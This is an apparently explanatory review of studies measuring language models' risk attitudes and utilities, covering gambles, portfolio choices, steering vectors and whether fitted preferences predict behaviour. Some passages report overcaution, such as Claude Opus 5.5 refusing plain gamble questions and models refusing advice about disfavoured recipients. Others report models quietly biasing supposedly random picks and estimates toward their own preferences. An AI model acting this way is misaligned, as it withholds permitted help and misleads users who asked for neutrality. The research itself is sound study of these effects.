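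Attaching a consequence to the tokens also tended to make models more cautious. The consequence could be computing hardware, stronger steering of the recipient's later responses towards helpfulness, or money for a person. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards the sure amount. The prompts did not specify how much hardware or steering each token would provide, so the models had to make their own assumptions about the stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices did not change with any beneficiary or consequence.

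The researchers also wrote thirteen realistic scenarios, each offering a choice between a sure result and an even chance of a better or worse one. Most models stayed close to expected value. Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six, especially those about its own position. In one, it could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10 that way. It chose the 14, although the gamble averaged 45, and explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake.

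If a researcher treats the number of independent decisions as utility, this answer looks like extreme risk aversion or a drastic underweighting of an even chance. But according to the model's explanation, that number is not what it aims to maximise. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that this explanation may not describe what caused the answer, but the example shows how a researcher can create a distortion by assuming the wrong utilities.

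To separate the effect of a story from the effect of its numbers, Mikaelson and colleagues measured each model on bare gambles of various sizes and spreads. They then compared each of 21 token games and scenarios with a bare gamble of the same shape. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, only a scenario about investing teachers' pensions made a clear difference. Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios.

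Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, became less cautious when the gambles came with a story. In its reasoning about the bare gambles, it often wrote that the decision maker's attitude to risk was unspecified, then picked a default. Its caution there seems to come from filling that gap, which is closer to constructing an answer than to reporting a standing preference.

### Why newer models are more stable

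Across five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, certainty equivalents generally became more stable and moved closer to expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both trends arose because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and act on it. A calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. In support of this explanation, early models came closer to expected value when they could reason in writing or see all the sure amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier.

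Older models could usually do the arithmetic too. The researchers used other language models to classify 13,538 answers that went against expected value, from both older and newer models. In all but three models, at least 93% of these answers included an expected value, which was rarely wrong. Older models more often chose against that value because of details in the scenario. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

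Mikaelson and colleagues compared older and newer models from seven families and found that context shifted the answer in 65 of 131 usable cases for the older models and 43 of 141 for the newer ones. This trend towards ignoring context is less general than the paper's summary suggests. The number of shifts fell from 39 to at most four across Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, so it must have risen from 26 to at least 39 across Llama, Kimi and GLM. It rose partly because the newer Llama and GLM models were more cautious about gambles presented without context, so a story that brought them close to expected value counted as a larger shift.

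A model can also give stable answers by following a fixed rule unrelated to expected value. When a bad result would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, some models refused the gamble under almost every wording, and their certainty equivalents moved by only 1% to 6% of the available range. When a bad result meant only less revenue or fewer trips, cautious answers moved by 15% to 24%. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that an explicit threshold gives the model one obvious rule to follow, while in the other scenarios it must decide each time what matters. Stable answers are therefore weak evidence for a stable utility function.

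### Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Opus 5 is the clearest exception to these trends among the leading models, and its written answers suggest why it is less stable. In the pension scenario, it chose between a fund with a certain return and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year for ten years. When the certain return was 5%, it chose the safe fund in one run and the risky fund in another. In both runs, it calculated that the risky fund would leave more money on average and considered the teachers' need for security.

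In its two answers, the model also made claims about risk aversion that seem to contradict each other. It first said that an investor with a risk aversion of about 5, on a standard scale for power utility functions, would prefer the safe fund. In the second answer, it said that even an investor at 10 would prefer the risky one. The first claim is correct for the money the fund holds after ten years, and the second for a single year's growth. The model therefore applied the same kind of utility function to two different quantities when given the same question. Averaging many such runs would give a certainty equivalent that matches neither argument, just as a mixture of orderings can produce a total that matches none of them.

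Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to answer. It refused every request in some of the token games it played for itself, and up to a third of requests about one of the bare gambles. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1% when the sure option was. On the same prompts, Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 requests. Mikaelson and colleagues left Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because of these refusals, but they also describe the refusals as extreme risk aversion. That description is doubtful, because a model that refuses the question has not chosen the sure amount, and a refusal rate that depends so heavily on the order of the options is weak evidence of its attitude to risk.

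## Measuring and changing the process inside a model

A formula fitted to a model's answers describes what the model chooses, not how it arrives at the choice. To study the process, researchers can look inside the model for a quantity that behaves like the fitted utilities or probability weights. They can also change part of the computation and see how the choices change. If a structural explanation is literally true of a model, researchers should be able to alter the distortion without changing the underlying utility function. The model would then value a 10% chance of a prize differently, but its trade-offs between prizes at fixed probabilities would stay the same. So far, researchers have mostly measured and shifted a model's overall attitude to risk, which is less specific.

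### The scores behind a choice

The last step of the computation is the easiest to read. A language model draws each token from the softmax of its logits, and Buchanan and Foster prove that this draw is equivalent to choice in a random utility model. Suppose each token i has a total score of sᵢ + τεᵢ, where sᵢ is its logit and τ is the temperature. The errors εᵢ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which a draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). The token with the highest total wins. To find how often token i wins, fix εᵢ, multiply together the chances that each rival has a lower total, and average over εᵢ. Substituting t = exp(−εᵢ) turns the average into

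P(i) = ∫ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, taken over t from 0 upwards,

where K is the sum of exp((sⱼ − sᵢ)/τ) over all tokens j, including i. This is the softmax formula.

The proof does not depend on where the logits come from, so even a network with random weights has utilities in this sense. The equivalence therefore cannot show that a model has a stable preference.

Reading the logits also does not reveal how the network computed them. At a temperature of 1, the gap between the logits of "A" and "B" is the logarithm of the odds of answering "A" rather than "B", which anyone could estimate by asking the question many times. Reading the gap directly only removes the sampling error.

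Buchanan and Foster's claim about preferences rests on a further assumption, and this one can fail. They assume that the logit gap between two options equals κ(V_A − V_B), with the same value function V and scale κ in every question.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

To test this assumption, Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose an annual financial portfolio. Each option had an expected return μ between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the return varies, between 10% and 55%. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. The value function was

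V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

which is the expected utility of a return x when u(x) = x − βx². A positive β means risk aversion, and at β = 0 only the expected return matters. Take a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 35%. The formula favours the safer portfolio if β is above 0.0042.

Six diagnostics, each scored from 0 to 1, checked whether the answers behaved like preferences:

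- Completeness: the model puts its probability on the listed letters and not on other tokens.
- Reflexivity: two identical portfolios get the same probability.
- Monotonicity: the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk.
- Transitivity: choices from three separate pairs do not form a cycle.
- Continuity: as one portfolio gradually improves from worse than a reference portfolio to better, the model passes through indifference.
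- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third, worse than both, joins the menu.

Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The other results varied.

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
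| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
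| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

A reflexivity score near zero means that the model almost always gives the same letter when the two portfolios are identical. Buchanan and Foster argue that this bias has no economic consequence, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way, and that it appears only when the options are identical. Data in their appendix contradict the second claim. They counted how often the seven open models picked the same position after the two portfolios were swapped. This never happened when one portfolio was clearly better, but it happened in 14% of pairs where one portfolio offered more return for more risk, and in 42% of pairs where both had equal value under the fitted formula. Position therefore decides a substantial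 share of the close choices, which reveal the most about a model's attitude to risk. The estimates of β correct for this by averaging over both orders.

The scores for irrelevant alternatives are harder to compare because they depend on the scale of a model's logits. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in the log-odds between the original portfolios, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 to a shift of about 0.16. But in the fitted formula, an extra percentage point of return, with σ² + μ² held fixed, moves Gemma's log-odds by 1.5 and Llama's by only 0.04. Adding the third portfolio was therefore equivalent to changing the expected return by roughly 1.8 percentage points for Gemma and roughly 4 for Llama. So Llama may be more easily influenced by an irrelevant option than Gemma, even though Llama has the best score and Gemma the worst.

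### What a portfolio menu leaves untested

Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns adding an option to a menu. It differs from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing two lotteries with a third. Buchanan and Foster did not test such mixtures. Their formula is also a form of expected utility for any value of β, so estimating β cannot reveal a violation.

The prompts do not specify the lotteries. An expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30% could describe a 10% chance of doubling the money and a 90% chance of no change, or a 90% chance of gaining 20% and a 10% chance of losing 80%. Under the quadratic formula, these two investments have the same value. Under prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the first is worth about as much as a sure gain of 15%, and the second is equivalent to a sure loss of about 4%. A model could therefore distort probabilities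 as strongly as people do, and the portfolio task would not reveal it.

For the same reason, the perfect monotonicity scores do not support the paper's claim that the models respect stochastic dominance. A portfolio with a higher average return and a lower standard deviation can offer a smaller chance of a very large gain, so an expected utility maximiser who likes risk could reasonably reject it.

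The quadratic formula describes the choices well but not completely. For the seven open models, it explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps on the main set of menus, which Buchanan and Foster selected to differ widely in risk and return. On menus drawn at random, it explained 48% to 71%. Logits contain no sampling noise, so the unexplained variation is a real departure from the formula.

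The estimates can also depend on the wording. When a compact format replaced the original sentences, Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is close to risk neutrality, and Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three versions, so its risk attitude is a better candidate for a stable preference, at least in this task.

### Why these models all look risk-averse

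Mikaelson and colleagues found that several recent models were close to risk-neutral in gambles for tokens and money, but every model in the portfolio study was risk-averse with the main prompt. The choice of models explains part of the difference, because the portfolio study left out reasoning models and many of its models were small or from earlier generations. GPT-4.1, which is closer in age to GPT-4o than to the newest models, was also clearly cautious in the token gamble.

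Qwen 3 8B appeared in both studies, however, and its results also differed, so a difference between models cannot account for the gap. It stayed within 4% of expected value in gambles averaging up to $10 million. In the portfolio task, under its fitted formula, a 10% expected return with a standard deviation of 30% is worth no more than a sure return of about 7%.

The chance to reason before answering does not seem to account for it either. Buchanan and Foster let four of their models explain their reasoning first, and all four remained risk-averse. Qwen 3 8B's β rose slightly, from 0.0031 to 0.0039, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050. Reasoning helps in a lottery question because the model has to work out the expected value, but the portfolio prompt already states each expected return, so reasoning can only affect how risk-averse the model is.

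The stakes also differ between the tasks. If the portfolio contains all of an investor's wealth, the estimates imply a coefficient of relative risk aversion of roughly 0.6 to 2.3, a range that includes logarithmic utility, which has a coefficient of 1. An agent with logarithmic utility and savings worth 1,000 tokens would value an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at 9.95 tokens, just below the expected value of 10. It would look risk-neutral in the token gamble and risk-averse in the portfolio task, so one utility function could produce both findings.

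That cannot fully explain the results for Qwen 3 8B, which stayed close to expected value even when millions of dollars were at stake. A prompt about portfolios and standard deviations may instead lead a model to repeat standard investment advice, which is to accept more risk only for more return. Testing this would require giving the same models the same distributions of money, once as portfolios and once as plain lotteries.

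### Steering the choices of Gemma

Researchers can intervene before the model produces its logits. Each layer of a language model adds to a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which carries information towards the output. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to this stream as the model runs. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) derived such vectors for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by linking the model's choices between gambles to its internal activity.

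They first mapped the model's preferences over gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. The model repeatedly chose between its current gamble and a new random one, and kept the one it chose. After 3,000 choices, the gambles it had kept most often counted as the most preferred. If the model chooses gamble y over gamble x with probability π(y)/(π(x) + π(y)), where π measures how attractive each gamble is, then switches from x to y are as frequent as switches from y to x when the model holds each gamble in proportion to π. Over a long run, the frequencies with which it holds the gambles are therefore proportional to π.

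Next, Zhu and colleagues asked the model to describe in one word how much each gamble appealed to it, and recorded its internal activity. They used a regression to predict the gambles' attractiveness from this activity, and took its weights as the steering vector. They tested the vector on four choices, including the familiar one between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and the same choice with losses. Adding the vector made the model choose the risky option more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A vector derived from the difference between words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect on these choices.

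Gemma's map of preferences resembled the predictions of neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory. With three fixed prizes, every gamble is a point in a triangle whose corners are the sure outcomes. In expected utility theory, lines of equal preference are straight and parallel because the formula is linear in the probabilities. In prospect theory, they are curved and fan out. The mismatch counts against both theories for this model, but Zhu and colleagues compared the maps by eye and used only one set of parameters for prospect theory. They did not fit either theory to the choices or estimate how much of the map's shape came from noise. The map is also based on the assumption that a single measure of attractiveness governs every choice, which is part of what a structural explanation has to establish.

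The steering experiment shows that activity related to the appeal of gambles can affect risky choices, but not how. Regressing attractiveness on internal activity identifies activity related to anything that makes a gamble appealing, including a large prize or a high chance of winning it. Steering with the resulting vector might therefore raise the utility of large prizes, increase the weight of their probabilities, or add a tendency to gamble.

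The main measure of success cannot separate these possibilities, because it averages the change in risky choices over gains and losses. Giving more weight to uncertain outcomes would make a gamble more attractive when the outcome is a gain, but less attractive when it is a loss. A general tendency to gamble would increase risk-taking in both cases. Comparing the results for gains and losses would be a simple first step. Common ratio questions and gambles with two prizes could then help separate probability weights from utilities.

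Other results suggest that the vector's effect is broad. It changed the model's ratings of how risky everyday activities are and its descriptions of wrongdoing. The model called stealing a television connection "not ethical" with one sign of the vector and "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts with the other. Zhu and colleagues also obtained a different vector when they measured preferences by the most the model would pay to play each gamble, instead of by its choices between gambles. The correlation between the two vectors was −0.63 in layer 1, close to zero in layer 10 and 0.64 in layer 41. If the model has a single internal representation of risk preference, at least one of these methods does not isolate it in the earlier layers.

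### Reasoning and induced emotion

Tak and colleagues found that models comply with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more often when they reason first. The researchers also used prompts and steering vectors to induce emotions and test whether they change models' risky choices. Compliance fell modestly when they induced an emotion, and fell further as they made the emotion stronger.

These axiom tests are easier than their names suggest. The prompts for the continuity and independence tests included an instruction to maximise money, so the answers partly measure how well the model follows that instruction. In the published example of an independence question, both options had a 33% chance of $10, and the remaining 67% chance was of $30 in one option and $20 in the other. Anyone who prefers more money chooses the option with $30, however much they distort probabilities. In the continuity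 example, the model had to choose between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, with the chance of $30 rising in steps. A model passes if it switches only once, but a model with a strongly distorted probability weighting function would also do that. High scores on questions like these are therefore good evidence of orderly answers but weak evidence against a common ratio effect.

More direct evidence comes from asking models to choose between a sure amount and a chance of a larger prize, without telling them to maximise. Tak and colleagues concentrated on Qwen3-4B. When it reasoned without an induced emotion, it switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure amount. Its fitted probability weights were nearly linear and its utility exponent was close to 1. Without reasoning, several models' choices barely responded to expected value.

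The model's probability weights were nearly linear, which leaves little distortion for a structural explanation to account for. However, the gambles had winning probabilities between 30% and 70%, and certainty effects and the overweighting of long shots arise mainly outside that range. The same model also gave higher average prices for buying everyday objects ($7.89) than for selling them ($5.17), so not all its valuations were as orderly as its choices between gambles.

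The model almost never gambled when the prompt told it to act as a frightened person. Its fitted weighting function became strongly convex, so even fairly high chances of winning had little weight, and its fitted utility exponent fell below 1. Prompts that induced anger made the model gamble more, even when the gamble had a lower expected value than the sure amount. Steering vectors for the same emotions had smaller effects than the prompts, and the model remained more responsive to the size of the payoffs.

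The fits do not show whether fear changed the utilities, the weights or both. Tak and colleagues use the utility function x^ρ and the weighting function

w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^a).

For a gamble with one prize, the certainty equivalent as a share of the prize is therefore

w(p)^(1/ρ) = exp(−(b/ρ)(−ln p)^a).

Only the ratio b/ρ affects this share. With a = 1, setting b = 2 and ρ = 1 gives the agent with w(p) = p² and utility equal to money, while setting b = 1 and ρ = 0.5 gives the agent with undistorted probabilities and a square-root utility function. No one-prize gamble can distinguish these two agents. Only the pattern of errors could allow b and ρ to be estimated separately. The convex weights and the lower exponent may therefore describe the same increase in caution.

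The written reasoning suggests how each method works. Asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, a model prompted to feel fear reasoned about what a frightened person would want and chose the money today. This is closer to playing a role than to having a changed preference. With a strong steering vector for fear, the reasoning became agitated and repetitive. The model also thought the question was about which option was worse, then gave the letter for $100 today, so its answer may reflect confusion rather than impatience. An intervention can change a model's choices by damaging its understanding of the question, so researchers need to check comprehension before interpreting the change as a new utility function or distortion.

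### Training a risk attitude into a model

Training changes a model's weights permanently, and standard training already affects how well a utility function describes the model's choices. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted many utility models to LLMs' choices between random lotteries and tested the best ones on new questions.

| Model | Training | Choices predicted correctly |
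|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base model | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Trained to follow instructions | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Trained on a reasoning model's answers | 60.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Base model | 74.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Trained to follow instructions | 82.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | Trained for mathematics | 73.7% |

In both families, the version trained to follow instructions was the most predictable. Instruction training may give a model more stable preferences, or it may only make its answers less random. Prediction accuracy alone does not distinguish these possibilities. If a model chose one option in 70% of runs on every question, even a perfect account of its preferences would predict only 70% of its answers. A model that always picked the option with the larger top prize would be easy to predict without weighing risk.

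The same researchers then trained models to imitate target utility functions, using lottery questions they had generated and answered with those functions. They report that this changed risk attitudes more reliably than prompting or including examples in the prompt. Prompts could still have large effects. On a 13-question scale of financial risk tolerance, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 15.9 when told to be cautious and 44.6 when told to be aggressive. But a prompt gives little control over the exact degree of risk aversion.

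Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards specific values of β, one towards 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and the other towards 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, the training reduced the difference between the model's logit gap and κ times the gap in V implied by the target β. On new portfolios, the estimated values of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456, close enough to the targets for practical purposes. They report that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but both fall outside the intervals calculated from their standard errors.

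This is strong evidence that training can make a model's answers follow a chosen utility function within one task, but much weaker evidence that the model now has a utility function it would use elsewhere. The new portfolios appeared in the same kind of question as the training examples, and the estimates used the formula training had imposed. Buchanan and Foster did not test whether the two models also differed in lottery choices or practical tasks.

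Their method could nevertheless help test structural explanations. Researchers could train a model to have a known utility function and a known probability distortion, then check whether they can recover both from its answers to the usual lottery questions. They could also retrain only the distortion and see whether the estimated utilities stay the same. If the estimated utilities changed, a similar shift in an ordinary model would be poor evidence that its values had changed.

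In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes using training differently, to penalise violations of the axioms directly. Buchanan and Foster included such penalties in their training, which rewarded the target risk attitude and penalised cycles, bias towards one position and changes caused by an irrelevant third option. For the more risk-averse model, the score for irrelevant alternatives was 0.587 in an earlier version of the training and 0.800 with these penalties. But the transitivity score fell from 0.999 to 0.958 even though the training penalised cycles, so reducing one kind of inconsistency can evidently increase another.

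A penalty on violations also does not determine which preferences the model ends up with. A model that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies every axiom, and so does one that prefers less money to more. Buchanan and Foster avoided such outcomes by also specifying a target utility function. Without a target, training could remove a common ratio violation in either of two ways consistent with the independence axiom. It could make the model take the 80% chance of 4,000 over the sure 3,000, or make it take the 25% chance of 3,000 over the 20% chance of 4,000.

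## Whether fitted preferences predict later behaviour

The practical reason to want a structural explanation is to predict behaviour. If a model's violations come from one utility function and one distortion, anyone who knows both can work out what the model will choose in untested cases.

### What the right formula would gain

Suppose an agent has linear utility and weights probabilities with Tversky and Kahneman's function at γ = 0.61. It values a 50% chance of 100 at about 42. A researcher who assumes expected utility with the power function x^σ can reproduce that value exactly by setting σ to about 0.80. The same exponent fits an even chance of any other prize or nothing, but the fitted model mispredicts the agent's valuations at other odds.

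| Chance of 100 | Agent's own value | Value under the fitted expected utility model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 18.6 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 90% | 71.2 | 87.7 |
| 99% | 91.2 | 98.8 |

The agent would pay 5 for the 1% chance, but the fitted model predicts that it would not pay even 1. The agent would also sell the 99% chance for 92, although the model predicts a minimum selling price of almost 99.

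Adding a weighting function does not solve the problem if all the data come from even odds. Linear utility with w(p) = p^1.25 also values the 50% chance at 42 and the 1% chance at 0.32. Even-odds gambles with two non-zero prizes would show that the power utility function is wrong, since the agent values an even chance of 100 or 36 at 63 and the fitted model values it at 66. But they would still determine only one point on the weighting curve, w(0.5). The even-odds gambles of Mikaelson and colleagues have the same limit.

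Researchers use "predict" for tests that differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest is to fit a formula to some of a model's answers and check whether it predicts the rest. A harder test is to predict the model's answers to a different kind of question about the same outcomes, such as which charity a user should support rather than which one the model prefers. The hardest is to predict how the model carries out a task when nobody has asked it to choose between outcomes.

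Abels and colleagues found a gap between one-shot questions and games, which shows that success on an easier test does not always carry over to a harder one. This may be because the questions came from established instruments that isolate one concern at a time, while in a game the model's own earnings trade off against its partner's earnings and the environment.

### Clear rankings and no extra effort

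*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* applies the easiest and the hardest kind of test to the same seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The models first chose between outcomes in four domains. Three covered lives saved, grouped by people's religion, people's nationality or animal species, and the fourth covered political policies. Utilities fitted with the method of Mazeika and colleagues predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain. Some of these choices were probably easy because one option saved many more lives, but the average was still 92.1% for the policies, which involved no such counts.

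For a competition, the models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The researchers told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. They then compared pairs of entries by the same model on the same task. In each pair, one entry came with an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other with an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

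| Comparison | Share won by the first kind of entry | Reliable improvements, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Instruction to try hard or no such instruction | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | – |

The 95% confidence interval for the preferred outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is small. The models could evidently produce better work that the judges could recognise. Telling a model to try hard added about 66 words to the average incident report, while promising a preferred outcome added fewer than two. A larger gap between the two utilities did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

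What this result counts against depends on how a preference is supposed to affect effort. An expected utility maximiser that finds effort costly chooses the effort e that maximises

P(e)U − c(e),

where P(e) is its chance of winning, U is how much better the promised outcome is than nothing, and c(e) is the cost of the effort. As U rises, it should work harder. If effort costs nothing, it should do its best for any outcome it likes at all, so a preferred outcome would make no difference. But then it could not do better when told to try hard, and these models could.

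The models may also have doubted the promise. A model that does not believe in the sponsor, or does not connect its effort with winning, has no reason to work harder for a better outcome, even if its preferences are real. A forced choice between two outcomes does not depend on either belief.

Models wrote worse entries when promised harmful outcomes, even with refusals excluded, which shows that a promise can affect the work. The researchers chose these outcomes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, and did not use the models' fitted rankings. The effect may therefore be a learned reluctance to assist with harm, or utilities may influence effort when they are low enough. Including the harmful outcomes in the original rankings would help distinguish these explanations. The evidence that fitted utilities don't motivate models is good for the outcomes in the four domains,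 but weaker for outcomes that a model would rank far below them.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of behaviour. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had five unnamed leading models compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs. They used each model's choices to rank the recipients, then measured how well the ranking predicted that model's behaviour in separate conversations.

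| Behaviour | Correlation with the preference ranking |
|---|---|
| Ranking 36 recipients directly | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 between 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to give advice about a recipient | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly when a recipient would benefit | 0.64 and 0.55 for two models, −0.24 for one, no significant relationship for two |

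The results for advice are the strongest, but the advice question is close to the one that produced the ranking. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues note may have implicitly permitted the models to use their own preferences. The refusals are more informative because the models were not asked to express a preference by refusing. They refused more often when the recipients ranked low, and a user who had never seen the ranking would not know why.

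For the reading questions, the prompt described a competition in which a correct answer would let the user donate the prize to a particular recipient. In the model with the correlation of 0.64, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The correlation is high despite this small difference because it measures only how well two orderings agree, and averaging over 9,427 questions makes even tiny differences detectable. Slama and colleagues also gave the models 53 general research tasks and 16 cybersecurity challenges. They found no reliable difference in performance between the five most preferred and five least preferred recipients, but they had too few trials to detect a small one.

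In both Slama and colleagues' study and the writing experiments, then, offering a model a preferred outcome did little for the quality of its work. The writing experiments are the better test of motivation, because extra effort can improve an essay more than it can improve an answer to a yes-or-no question about a short passage. Slama and colleagues also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so their results apply mainly to quick answers.

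They suggest two explanations for the weak effects. Training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of preferences on performance, or the preferences may be learned associations that produce consistent rankings without guiding action. The difference matters for safety because suppressed preferences could reappear in a model with weaker training or in a situation where it is less clear what would help the user. The experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

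### Preferences that influence supposedly neutral answers

In some tasks, preferences influence answers even when the user asks for neutrality. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities around Los Angeles. In separate conversations, a user asked the model to settle a disagreement between friends by picking randomly between two of the activities. The models picked activities they preferred more often, and the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it ranged from 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.82 for GPT-5.5. The correlation disappeared when the models had a tool for flipping a coin.

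The models may have been trying to protect the user, for example by avoiding dangerous activities, so Betley and colleagues also asked how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. These ratings predicted the picks almost as well as the models' own preferences did. When the researchers controlled for the ratings, the models' own preferences still helped predict the picks of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the welfare ratings better explained those of Opus 4.8.

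In another experiment, the user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet with a friend. The bet would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that favoured the good cause. This is less direct evidence about fitted preferences, because Betley and colleagues inferred the models' values from the shift itself.

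These findings are compatible with the writing experiments if preferences influence behaviour most when the answer alone can secure the preferred outcome. Picking an activity or giving a number above a threshold is still a choice between outcomes, even if the user doesn't present it as one, but improving an essay requires the model to do many things better for the sake of a later reward. An exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues does not fit this distinction well, because models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

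These experiments test whether the utilities guide behaviour. They do not test whether the model distorts probabilities, because none of them varies the probability of an outcome. A weighting function can help to predict behaviour only in tasks that involve risk, and in those tasks the model usually has to estimate the probabilities itself.

### How a wrong belief can look like a distorted preference

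Suppose an agent has linear utility and does not distort probabilities, but wrongly believes that a fair coin lands heads only 42% of the time. It will pay up to 42 for a bet that wins 100 on heads. A researcher who assumes that the agent knows the coin is fair will conclude that the agent weights a 50% chance as 0.42.

A bet on tails distinguishes the two explanations. The agent with the wrong belief will pay 58 for it, while an agent that distorts probabilities will pay 42, the same as it pays for a bet on heads. If someone convinces each agent that the coin is fair, the one with the wrong belief will then pay 50 for either bet, but the one that distorts probabilities will still pay 42.

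Asking a model for its beliefs helps only if its answer reflects what guides its actions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a way to test this without assuming a shape for the model's utility function. In four medical settings, a model read a description of a patient and stated the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, it chose what to do about the same patient. The researchers also knew whether the patient had the condition.

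If the stated probability contains all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, the model's action should give no further information about illness. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of illness, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses illness in 40 of the 100, and 20 of those 40 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60. The model's decisions then separate the ill from the healthy better than its stated probabilities do, so it must have used information that those probabilities left out.

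Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent with the stated beliefs would pass this test even if its choices included random error. They also show that this holds for agents described by prospect theory, because such an agent still gives two patients with the same stated probability the same weight, and so has the same chance of taking any given action for both. A distortion of the stated probabilities therefore cannot explain why a model fails.

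The test assumes that the model's utilities depend only on the action and whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model diagnoses illness more readily in older patients because it assigns lower utility to missing a diagnosis in them. If older patients are also ill more often, the test will count this preference as an undisclosed belief. A model that acts at random and states random probabilities would also pass, so passing does not prove that a model holds a belief. Yamin and colleagues therefore also check whether the model's actions shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises.

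They found that the stated probabilities did not fully capture what the models used, although the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. For those models, stated probabilities reasonably approximate beliefs in tasks of this kind.

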